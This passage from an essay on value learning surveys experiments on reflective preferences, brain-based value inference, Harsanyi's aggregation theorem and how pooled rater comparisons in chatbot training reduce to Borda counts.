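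The online participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that more reflection would lead everyone to accept independence.

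Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment, with 451 people, on the rule about removing an option. They found good evidence that people consider it a mistake to violate that rule or transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C). They found no such evidence for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. If so, a choice that a person doesn't change during the experiment could be a considered preference or a mistake they still don't recognize.

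### Do people end up in the same place twice?

After people revise their choices to make them consistent, an experiment can test whether they would reach the same choices again. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with 596 Cornell University students, 237 of whom attended two sessions two to four weeks apart. The students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices appeared in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall odds. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently.

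For the 237 students, the share of possible inconsistencies between forms that actually occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. The share of possible cycles that occurred, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When the screen showed two answers that already agreed, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't simply changing answers because someone asked about them.

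Students' choices in the two sessions became only slightly more alike. When the choices they made at the start of each session are compared, 68.1% matched, and at the end 72.2% did. Disagreement between sessions therefore fell by about an eighth, while inconsistency fell by almost two thirds. Many students faced different amounts of money the second time, which could explain some of the disagreement. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that students were moving toward the same preferences in both sessions. That seems right, but the students hadn't moved far, and each had gone through the same procedure twice.

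Reconsidering also didn't make students more likely to follow one of the rules, that a later investment choice shouldn't depend on having turned down a safe option earlier. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some of them may really care about what they gave up. In a separate analysis, Benjamin and colleagues assumed that each student had a stable attitude to risk, described by a standard formula, and sometimes answered with random error. The variance of the errors fell by about 70%, while the average attitude to risk didn't clearly change. If the assumptions are correct, this small amount of reflection mostly removed noise.

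Benjamin and colleagues assume that choices made under better conditions are closer to what people would choose under ideal ones, but they acknowledge that this may be false. It would be false for Maya if she heard argument A before argument B, because her view after hearing only A would be further from her final view than her starting view was. The students showed no such reversals within a session, but a session lasted at most two hours.

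### Does the procedure decide the answer?

If people would reach the same view by any reasonable route, changing an experiment's details shouldn't change its results much. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed several details of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule, and let participants reconsider all the choices related to it at once. They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules.

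In one of their examples, a random number decides what both gambles pay:

| Chance | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Gamble 2 only a 38% chance. A standard rule therefore favors Gamble 1. Someone might still choose Gamble 2 because they would hate to get nothing when the other gamble would have paid €30.

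Among 237 participants, support for four standard rules averaged 61%, compared with about 85% in the earlier study. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 30% were mistakes and 70% were intentional.

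We can't directly compare these figures with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Their experiment let people revise a choice only if they had first endorsed the rule it broke, and it used different participants and mostly different gambles. But the contrast makes it hard to say that either experiment has found what people want on reflection. A designer who used one experiment would correct many choices that a designer who used the other would respect.

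Benjamin and colleagues review other studies that gave people arguments on both sides. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives read arguments for and against several rules, then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour. After that, most of their choices followed the rules, though later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the discussion. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments without a discussion. Their participants found the argument against the independence rule more convincing, yet in one of the two problems most of them made the choice that rule recommends.

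Asking people to write down their reasons can reduce the influence of wording. In one experiment, it eliminated the effect of describing a choice in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. In three others, it only reduced such effects. Benjamin and colleagues caution that writing down reasons makes people worse at some tasks, including ones that rely on feelings, so it doesn't clearly count as an improvement.

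Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, involve more reflection. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. Comparing participants with a randomized control group identifies the average effect of that particular event. If opponents end up closer together, that is some evidence that discussion can reduce disagreement. But they all read the same briefing and talked to each other, so different materials and discussions might have led them to agree on something else.

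A direct test of path dependence would give two random groups the same arguments in opposite orders. Different average views afterward would show that order matters, but similar averages wouldn't rule it out. Suppose one argument supports equality and the other opposes it, and half of the participants are always persuaded by the first argument they hear and the other half by the last. Half of each group would end up favoring equality, even though every person's final view depends on the order. To detect this, an experimenter would have to observe the same person hearing the arguments for the first time in both orders, which is impossible.

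### Intervening to reveal a bias

Interventions can also show how someone interprets evidence, which matters if we want to correct their mistakes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a user who repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown probability of success. The user learns from the results by Bayes' rule. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

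Suppose Clara consults one of two advisers each day. The first makes correct predictions 60% of the time and the second 20%. Clara has a fixed bias: she remembers a correct prediction as correct only 30% of the time, and a wrong one as correct 80% of the time. If an adviser's true success rate is $\mu$, and she remembers successes and failures as successes with probabilities $u$ and $v$, the rate she experiences is

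$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

The first adviser therefore seems to Clara to be right $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 50\%$ of the time, and the second 70%, so she will come to prefer the worse adviser. Dora has no bias and lives in a town where the advisers really are right 50% and 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two women start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, any given sequence of choices is as likely from Clara as from Dora. In simulations with this bias and five others, algorithms for telling biased users from unbiased ones were right about half the time, the same as guessing. An observer who also saw how often the predictions came true could tell the two kinds of user apart.

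Confirmation bias works differently, because how people perceive a result depends on what they already believe. In the model, a user always notices successes but may mistake a failure for a success, and this becomes much more likely as their confidence in the option grows. Such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

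The same tendency makes this bias detectable. If the observer makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will soon give it up, while a user with confirmation bias will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the user is already confident enough in the option and the bias has the form they assume. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two to a high degree when the observer could also force the user to keep choosing the option, and 27 when the observer could only control the results.

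This test can fail when the bias is fixed. Suppose Clara forgets half of the correct predictions but never remembers a wrong one as correct, so $v = 0$. Her advisers seem to her to be right 30% and 10% of the time. Dora is unbiased, and her advisers really are right 30% and 10% of the time. The two women would still behave identically under the test, because both record every forced failure as a failure. Forced successes should distinguish them, since Clara would forget half and Dora none, but Biechy and colleagues analyze only forced failures. If $v$ is greater than zero, forced failures affect the two women differently, though nobody has worked out how reliably this would identify the bias. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

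All of this assumes that the user wants successes and that only their perception is in doubt. A real person who returns to an adviser after 16 failures may be loyal to an old friend, which is a value, not a bias. Biechy and colleagues accept that habits, changing goals and strategic behavior could also explain people's choices. They haven't tested the method on people, who would probably get frustrated or leave after 16 failures in a row. They also say that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited.

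### Could the experiment create the preference?

People may also form a preference because an experimenter asks for one. Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) review decades of research on this and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". People often rank options differently when they choose between them than when they rate or price them. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference had been weak or uncertain. This is a serious concern for an idealized target because people are likely to have weak or uncertain preferences about questions they have never considered.

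When the Cornell students were asked why they had changed an inconsistent choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the questions had given them new preferences, since both interpretations predict the same revised choices.

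Further tests can suggest whether an experiment created a preference or revealed one the person already had. If the preference disappears within weeks, or appears only after one style of questioning, the experiment probably created it. If very different procedures lead to the same preference and it lasts, the person is more likely to have had it already. But this isn't conclusive, because a created preference can last, and different procedures can push people in the same direction.

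How much this matters depends on the target. If a designer wants to know what Denny wanted all along, reflection that creates a preference contaminates the evidence. But $V(d)$ is what he wants *after* the reflection, and that can be a definite fact even if the reflection created it. The designer then has to treat the questions, their wording and the interviewer as part of $d$, and justify choosing them over others that would have created different preferences.

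Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than treat those preferences as fixed. Among other things, they want people to endorse any changes on reflection, and they want those changes to be free of manipulation. A designer would still have to decide when to ask for that endorsement, because people may reject a change beforehand and endorse it afterward. In Carlsmith's example, an altruist would object to becoming an egoist, but would endorse the change after reading a novel that turns its readers into egoists.

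## Would complete knowledge of the brain settle it?

No experimenter can watch Maya hear the same two arguments for the first time in both orders. But a powerful enough computer with a complete physical description of her brain and body could simulate her from the same starting state any number of times. A designer could then define the idealized target as the output of a stated procedure run on that description. Given that procedure, the description would determine the target, and finding it would only require running the computation.

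### Running a procedure on a person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines idealized deliberation roughly as deliberation by a simulated person, where the simulation is the simplest model that reproduces the real person's observed behavior. With a complete physical description of the person, nobody would have to guess at the model.

Let $s$ be a person's complete physical state and $D(s)$ the procedure's output. Two people with the same $s$ have the same $D(s)$, so $s$ identifies $D(s)$ under Koopmans and Reiersol's definition. This requires no further assumption about human error, because the designer has defined the target as the simulated person's conclusion.

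Complete knowledge of the brain would be a large gain over behavioral data. We could simulate Denny from the same moment with and without the evening spent imagining the lives he could save. That would show what the real Denny would have done had he spent the evening differently, which no randomized experiment can show. We could also simulate a thousand years of his reflection instead of extrapolating from 20 hours. In principle, his complete policy would give the same answers, since it specifies what he does in every situation. But nobody can observe a complete policy, whereas we could compute the parts we never see from his physical state at one moment and the laws of physics.

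The result may still be uncertain if chance events in the brain affect what people conclude. Suppose that in 1,000 simulations from the same state, Denny donates the money in 620 and buys the piano in 380. More simulations would measure these shares more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether the target is the more common choice, some mixture of the two, or nothing. Yudkowsky wanted his system to stop or ask for help when the spread was too great.

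The larger choice is now which procedure to use. A simulated Denny has to see and hear something, so the designer must choose his surroundings, his library, the people he talks to and whether he knows he is a simulation. The procedure also includes the order of the arguments, and depending on that order, Maya could reach either of two final views from the same $s$. Complete knowledge of the brain leaves only one account of her, but it doesn't narrow the set of reasonable procedures.

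A participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries that people's fundamental norms do little to determine their moral views, which depend heavily on their environment and the status games they take part in. If so, the choice of simulated companions could matter as much as the choice of person. Leaving Denny alone would not avoid influencing him, because a thousand years of solitude would also affect his views and might well drive him mad. The designer would then need a rule for distinguishing his considered conclusions from the effects of a breakdown.

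If simulating a thousand years of thought takes too much computation, an AI system would have to predict the result, perhaps badly. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Looking for the reward function inside

A designer who doesn't want to choose a simulated environment could instead look for Nora's values in her current brain. Internal data can distinguish people who behave identically, just as it could distinguish three different simple programs that always take cake over fruit.

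| What the program stores | Its rule | What it takes if we add 2 to the number for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, fruit 0 | Take the higher number | Fruit |
| Cake −1, fruit 0 | Take the lower number | Cake |
| No numbers | Take cake | There is no number to change |

Watching the programs choose would never distinguish them, but reading or editing their code would do so immediately. Internal data can also reveal a desire that never affects behavior. Suppose Nora wants to sing, but something in her brain blocks every action or remark that would express this. She has the same policy as someone with no interest in singing, and only examining her brain could reveal the difference.

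It is harder to establish what the numbers mean. The same code for taking the lower number could belong to a woman who hates cake and always picks what she hates, or to a woman who stores how much she dislikes each dessert and sensibly picks the one she dislikes less. Nora's blocked desire raises a similar question, because the block could be a fault that keeps her from what she wants or part of how she pursues something she cares about more.

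Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is the agent's policy. White-box knowledge is the algorithm that produces the policy, including how its parts connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for what the parts are, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Complete access to a brain would provide the algorithm but not these labels.

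Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from a policy, but not for labeling the algorithm's parts. Suppose we require only that observations affect both beliefs and preferences, and that both affect the choice of action. We could swap the labels on the belief and preference modules and still meet the requirement. We could also shrink both modules to wires that pass information along, and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This second labeling amounts to the Nora who wants nothing, and it's simpler than a sensible labeling because it doesn't have to specify where the real modules begin and end.

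One reply to Armstrong is that good labels are useful for prediction. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, for example, an account that separates each team's aim from its skills only has to swap the aims, while an account without that separation has to describe all the movements again. Similarly, separating Nora's preferences from her beliefs helps predict how she'll change her plans when she learns something new. Armstrong answered that the division that best simplifies a description may not be the one that best isolates preferences, and he accepted that researchers should investigate this empirically. The hockey example does make the most arbitrary labels look unlikely, but it's less helpful when several parts of a brain all seem to qualify as "preferences".

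Researchers can narrow the options by assuming, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Armstrong calls these structural assumptions. They seem reasonable, but people have to supply them because white-box data contain no labels to check them against.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied two parts of the brain that both look like sources of value. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react in similar ways. Berridge uses these reactions to measure what he calls "liking". He measures "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches a reward, works for it or consumes it. Many scientists once thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, in which case it should affect both liking and wanting.

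Berridge and Terry Robinson reviewed the evidence in 1998, including experiments in which they had destroyed almost all of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but showed no greater liking when they tasted sugar.

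Wanting can also change before liking does. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely short of salt for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

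An observer who saw only a rat without dopamine ignoring its food would probably conclude that it placed no value on sugar. Brain data can correct that mistake, but they don't determine whether a system should serve wanting or liking. Suppose a scan of Nora's brain shows that her wanting is 0.9 for cake and 0.4 for fruit, while her liking is 0.3 for cake and 0.6 for fruit. A system that serves her wanting would bring cake, while one that serves her liking would bring fruit. Better scans would make all four numbers more accurate, but the two systems would still choose different foods.

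Berridge and Robinson argue that repeated drug use can make the wanting system overreact, so that people crave a drug intensely without enjoying it more. The craving looks like an error because many of these people say they would rather not have it. That judgment is a further signal, beyond wanting and liking. Counting liking as the value and wanting as the error seems natural in cases of addiction, but without that judgment, parents who get up at night for a crying baby would also be mistaken by the same rule, because they don't enjoy it.

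The names of the signals also depend on an assumption. Berridge often puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to distinguish these brain processes from conscious desires and feelings. His measure of liking assumes that licking the lips indicates something like pleasure. This is well supported, since the reactions weaken when an animal is full and reverse after a taste has made it ill. But it is still the kind of label that Armstrong says observers must provide.

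### A criterion for having a goal

Perhaps we could use a general criterion to determine from a program whether it has a goal, and which one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes one based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent. The paper classifies a system as a "device" if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and as an "agent" if a goal does. The test uses only the system's behavior, so we could apply it to a simulated brain as easily as to a living person.

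Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the possible devices, and $M_g$ its probability averaged over all the possible goals, with simple devices and goals counting for more in the general version. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near this temperature". A neural network that plays Go is a clear case, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal settings.

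Orseau and colleagues tested the criterion on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four colored balloons. The experimenter dictated the triangle's movements. The allowed goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the allowed devices reacted to their last move and whatever was in front of them. The published likelihoods imply these odds:

| Movement of the triangle | Odds |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | About 270 million to 1 for a device |
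| Straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Almost 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another, if agents may change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| The same movement, if they may not | About 1 trillion to 1 for a device |

The criterion excludes degenerate explanations because of what it allows as a goal. Wanting to run in circles wasn't one of the four goals, and in the general version a goal that listed every step would receive very little weight. The last two rows show how much depends on these decisions. The movements are the same in both, but the conclusion switches from near certainty in one direction to near certainty in the other depending on whether agents are assumed to change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a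 subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

A criterion requiring only that behavior be optimal for some goal would exclude hardly anything. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of environment and goal. They construct an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible forever. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), treats goals and beliefs as a perspective an observer can choose to adopt, not an inherent property of the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) formally defines when a physical system counts as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The definition depends on several prior commitments, each of which probably has alternatives that would lead to a different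 notion of agency.

### Scoring a program against its possible goals

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to infer goals from programs. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which she described on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for learners who can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. The first step, set out in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, is to work out which programs the physical universe is running. Roughly, if a robot would move left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the universe is running that program. This could locate a person in a description of the world without anyone marking where the person is.

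The next step scores the program against a possible goal $U$. Draw policies at random from some baseline, and find how often one of them serves $U$ at least as well as the program does. In bits, the score is

$$g(U) = -\log_2 \Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well on } U).$$

If only one policy in 1,024 does as well, $g(U)$ is 10. Kosoy's later plan for aligning AI uses this score to infer what a person wants. The plan treats a goal $U$ as more plausible when $g(U) - K(U)$ is larger, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $U$.

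This subtraction is meant to exclude degenerate goals, but whether it does depends on the baseline. Suppose Nora's policy consists of a million yes-or-no choices, and the shortest program for it takes 600,000 bits. If the baseline makes every sequence of choices equally likely, the goal "do exactly what Nora does" scores $1{,}000{,}000 - 600{,}000 = 400{,}000$. A more sensible goal might take only 10,000 bits to specify, but if one policy in $2^{300{,}000}$ achieves it as well as hers does, it scores $300{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 290{,}000$, which is lower than the degenerate goal's score.

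Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favors simple policies. Nora's exact policy then comes up about once in $2^{600{,}000}$ draws, and the degenerate goal's score falls to about zero. Wanting nothing also scores about zero, since every policy serves that goal equally well. The sensible goal with its sign reversed scores about −10,000, because most policies serve that reversed goal better than hers does. The sensible goal beats all of these if fewer than one baseline policy in $2^{10{,}000}$ serves it as well as hers does. That condition may hold for someone who pursues simple goals skillfully, but it could fail for someone who pursues complicated goals clumsily.

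The method therefore assumes that people serve their own goals better than chance would. This mild assumption rules out the possibility that Nora hates everything she chooses. Systematic mistakes are harder to exclude. Suppose Nora always puts off going to the dentist and regrets it. Adding a taste for delay to her goal might make the goal 30 bits longer to describe, and if it raised $g(U)$ by more than 30, the method would count the delay as something she values. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, which uses an earlier name for the plan, raises a similar worry that human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate from values.

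Infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts which goals are possible, because it requires that running more computations never makes things worse. For an agent that can only see a red room or a green room, seeing nothing must be at least as bad as seeing either, however much it hates red. The destruction of the universe must be the worst outcome. But people can easily imagine lives they would consider worse than death, so this requirement may exclude their true values. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she still describes the alignment plan as hypothesized.

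### The case for ignoring the brain

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would object to this search. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argued that brain data can neither support nor refute an economic model of preferences. In such a model, "Nora prefers cake to fruit" means that she would choose cake. The model includes no assumptions about how her brain works, so no discovery about dopamine can contradict it. They allowed that neuroscience might inspire better models, but economists would still have to judge those models by how well they explain choices. On this view, someone who cites Nora's liking signal as evidence that she really prefers fruit has changed the meaning of "prefers".

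The economist Colin Camerer replied that brain data can help predict choices and decide between theories that fit the same past choices. This reply succeeds even if we accept Gul and Pesendorfer's definition. Denny's choice after a thousand years of reflection would still be a choice, though nobody will ever observe it. His choices so far are weak evidence of what it would be, but we could in principle calculate it from a complete description of his brain. Brain data are therefore evidence about an idealized target whenever the target is defined in terms of what a person would choose or say under stated conditions.

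The reply doesn't settle whether a system should serve what Nora wants or what she likes. Two designers with the same scan of her brain could agree about every choice she would make in any situation and still bring her different desserts, because one serves what she wants and the other what she likes.

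## Can one target for many people be recovered?

Suppose designers know exactly what Ann and Bob would each want after the right improvements. Ann and Bob's town can build a park or a library, and the designers want to choose the one with the higher total utility.

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Ann, with her utilities tripled | 9 | 6 |
| New total | 10 | 9 |

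Tripling Ann's utilities changes none of her choices. She still prefers the park, and she accepts the same gambles, because the expected value of every gamble has tripled too. But the park now has the higher total utility.

In general, if $u_i$ describes person $i$'s choices, so does $a_i u_i + b_i$ for any positive $a_i$ and any $b_i$. The total for an option $x$ then becomes

$$\sum_i a_i u_i(x) + \sum_i b_i.$$

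The second sum is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one wins, but the multipliers $a_i$ can. Here the library wins if Ann's multiplier is less than twice Bob's, and the park wins if it is more than twice Bob's, so choices identify the better option only when nobody disagrees about it.

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparing how much people gain, which a sum requires, from comparing how well off they are. A designer who wants to help whoever is worst off needs the second kind of comparison. In the original table, the library is better by this standard, because its worst-off person has 2 and the park's has 1. If we add 10 to both of Bob's utilities, the park becomes better, even though Bob's choices don't change.

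### Is there anything to observe?

Economists once argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has many. Lionel Robbins objected in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that this goes beyond the evidence. We can observe that one person cares more about her tenth dollar than her millionth, but not that a poor man gets more satisfaction from a dollar than a rich man does.

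Robbins returned to the subject in a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997). He recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim, but he saw no way to refute it by the methods that settle other factual disputes. He was willing to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, and he thought his dispute with other economists had little practical consequence.

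Harsanyi replied that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He proposed that a person's utility depends on her circumstances $A$ and her psychological characteristics $R$ through a function $V(A,R)$ that is the same for everyone. We know little about $V$, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but he pointed out that this doesn't make them meaningless.

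This is a good answer to someone who says the comparison is undefined, but it doesn't show that choices identify it. For any positive function $c(R)$, the alternative

$$V'(A,R) = c(R)\,V(A,R)$$

predicts the same choices for every possible person. A complete brain scan would reveal Ann's $R$ and Bob's, but we would still need an assumption about $c$. One could assume that it hardly differs between people with similar brains, which seems reasonable but is no help in comparing people who are very different.

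### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi is better known for a theorem in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). It assumes that each person and society as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Society's preferences must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

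To see why, suppose one plan gives Ann 4 and Bob 0, a second gives Ann 0 and Bob 4, and a third gives them 2 each. A coin flip between the first two plans has an expected value of 2 for each person, so Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the flip and the third plan. Society must be indifferent as well. Because society also values gambles at their average, the third plan's social value must be halfway between those of the first two. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum

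$$W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B$$

has this property in every case.

Some people reject the assumption about society. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that if only one of two people can have something, flipping a coin for it may be better than giving it to one of them, because the flip gives both a fair chance. A weighted sum can't include the value of that chance.

Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't determine the weights. Tripling $u_A$ and dividing $w_A$ by three leaves $W$ unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until we have chosen units for Ann and Bob. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and so would maximize average utility. But to do this, she has to decide whether being Ann with a park is better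 than being Bob with a library, which is the comparison we were missing.

### Choosing a common scale

A designer can choose the units by a rule. A popular one sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. If the only options are a park and a library, and Ann and Bob disagree about which is better, the two options tie under this rule.

Suppose the options also include a landfill. If Ann rates it −7 and Bob rates it 1, the same as the park, then Ann's preference for the park over the library spans only a tenth of her range, while Bob's preference for the library spans all of his. The library wins by 1.9 to 1. If Bob rates the landfill −7 and Ann rates it 2, the same as the library, the park wins by 1.8 to 1. The landfill scores 0 in both cases, but Ann's and Bob's ratings of it determine whether the town builds the library or the park.

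Another rule gives everyone's utilities the same standard deviation. Suppose a different town has four options. Carl values a park at 1, a library at 0.1, and a pool and a theater at 0. Dina values the library and the pool at 1 and the others at 0. The rule based on each person's best and worst options chooses the library, by 1.1 to 1. The rule based on standard deviations gives Carl's utilities more weight than Dina's, because he cares about little besides the park, and chooses the park by about 2.4 to 2.2.

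These rules are identifying assumptions, like the economists' assumption that one action's reward is known. They can be defended as ways of giving people an equal say. They are doubtful as claims about how much people gain, because someone whose options range from agony to relief probably has more at stake than someone choosing between two pleasant holidays.

### Waiting for agreement

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition relies on agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. If Ann and Bob both prefer the library to a landfill, the library has the higher total utility, whatever units are used for each person. An AI that acted only on unanimous wishes would not need to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences.

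It might also do very little. If ten people ranked options at random, they would all agree about a given pair only once in 512. Real people agree far more often, especially about disasters, but they would probably disagree about many of the good futures. Doing nothing also favors the people who like things as they are.

Yudkowsky didn't require unanimity. He wanted to require less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of outcomes than to steer it into one, and he thought that a strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Not requiring unanimity lets the AI do more, but the AI then needs a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. He later treated these rules as optional, partly because requiring so much agreement might make it too hard to replace the programmers' initial design.

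### When answers are pooled

Companies that train chatbots usually have much less information than Ann's and Bob's complete preferences. They pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single score to each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, this standard method, given unlimited data, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each would win against a randomly chosen alternative. It does so because the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, and a higher score always predicts a higher win rate.

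Their example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that includes the information, so the standard method learns to leave it out.

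The method does rank answers by average utility if raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. The grant doesn't meet this condition because it matters enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no fixed rule for turning anonymous comparisons into scores always ranks answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

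*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with noisy raters. One third of them value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so the standard method ranks them first.

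The result can also depend on which answers the company compares. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sample reverses the ranking of the other two. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each option appears could change the ranking for 306 of them.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state the underlying problem in terms of welfare. Let $r_i(X)$ be the value of answer X to person $i$, and let $F$ convert a difference in value into a probability of choosing X over Y. Pooled data reveal the average of $F(r_i(X) - r_i(Y))$, while total welfare depends on the average of $r_i(X) - r_i(Y)$ itself. Unless $F$ is a straight line, different populations can have the same first average and different second ones. Here are three,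 using the usual formula for noisy choice:

| Raters | Share choosing X | Average value of X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| All are indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| One third choose X 90% of the time, the rest 30% | 50% | +0.17 |
| One third choose X 10% of the time, the rest 70% | 50% | −0.17 |

This example assumes that everyone's utilities are already in the same units. The difficulty is that the pooled data don't show who gave which answers.

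Halpern and colleagues also describe how much welfare can be lost this way if every person's values lie between 0 and 1. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. When $\eta$ is large, any rule that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can achieve only about $2/\eta$ of the best possible welfare for some population, or roughly a tenth at $\eta = 20$. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

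### What more data would add

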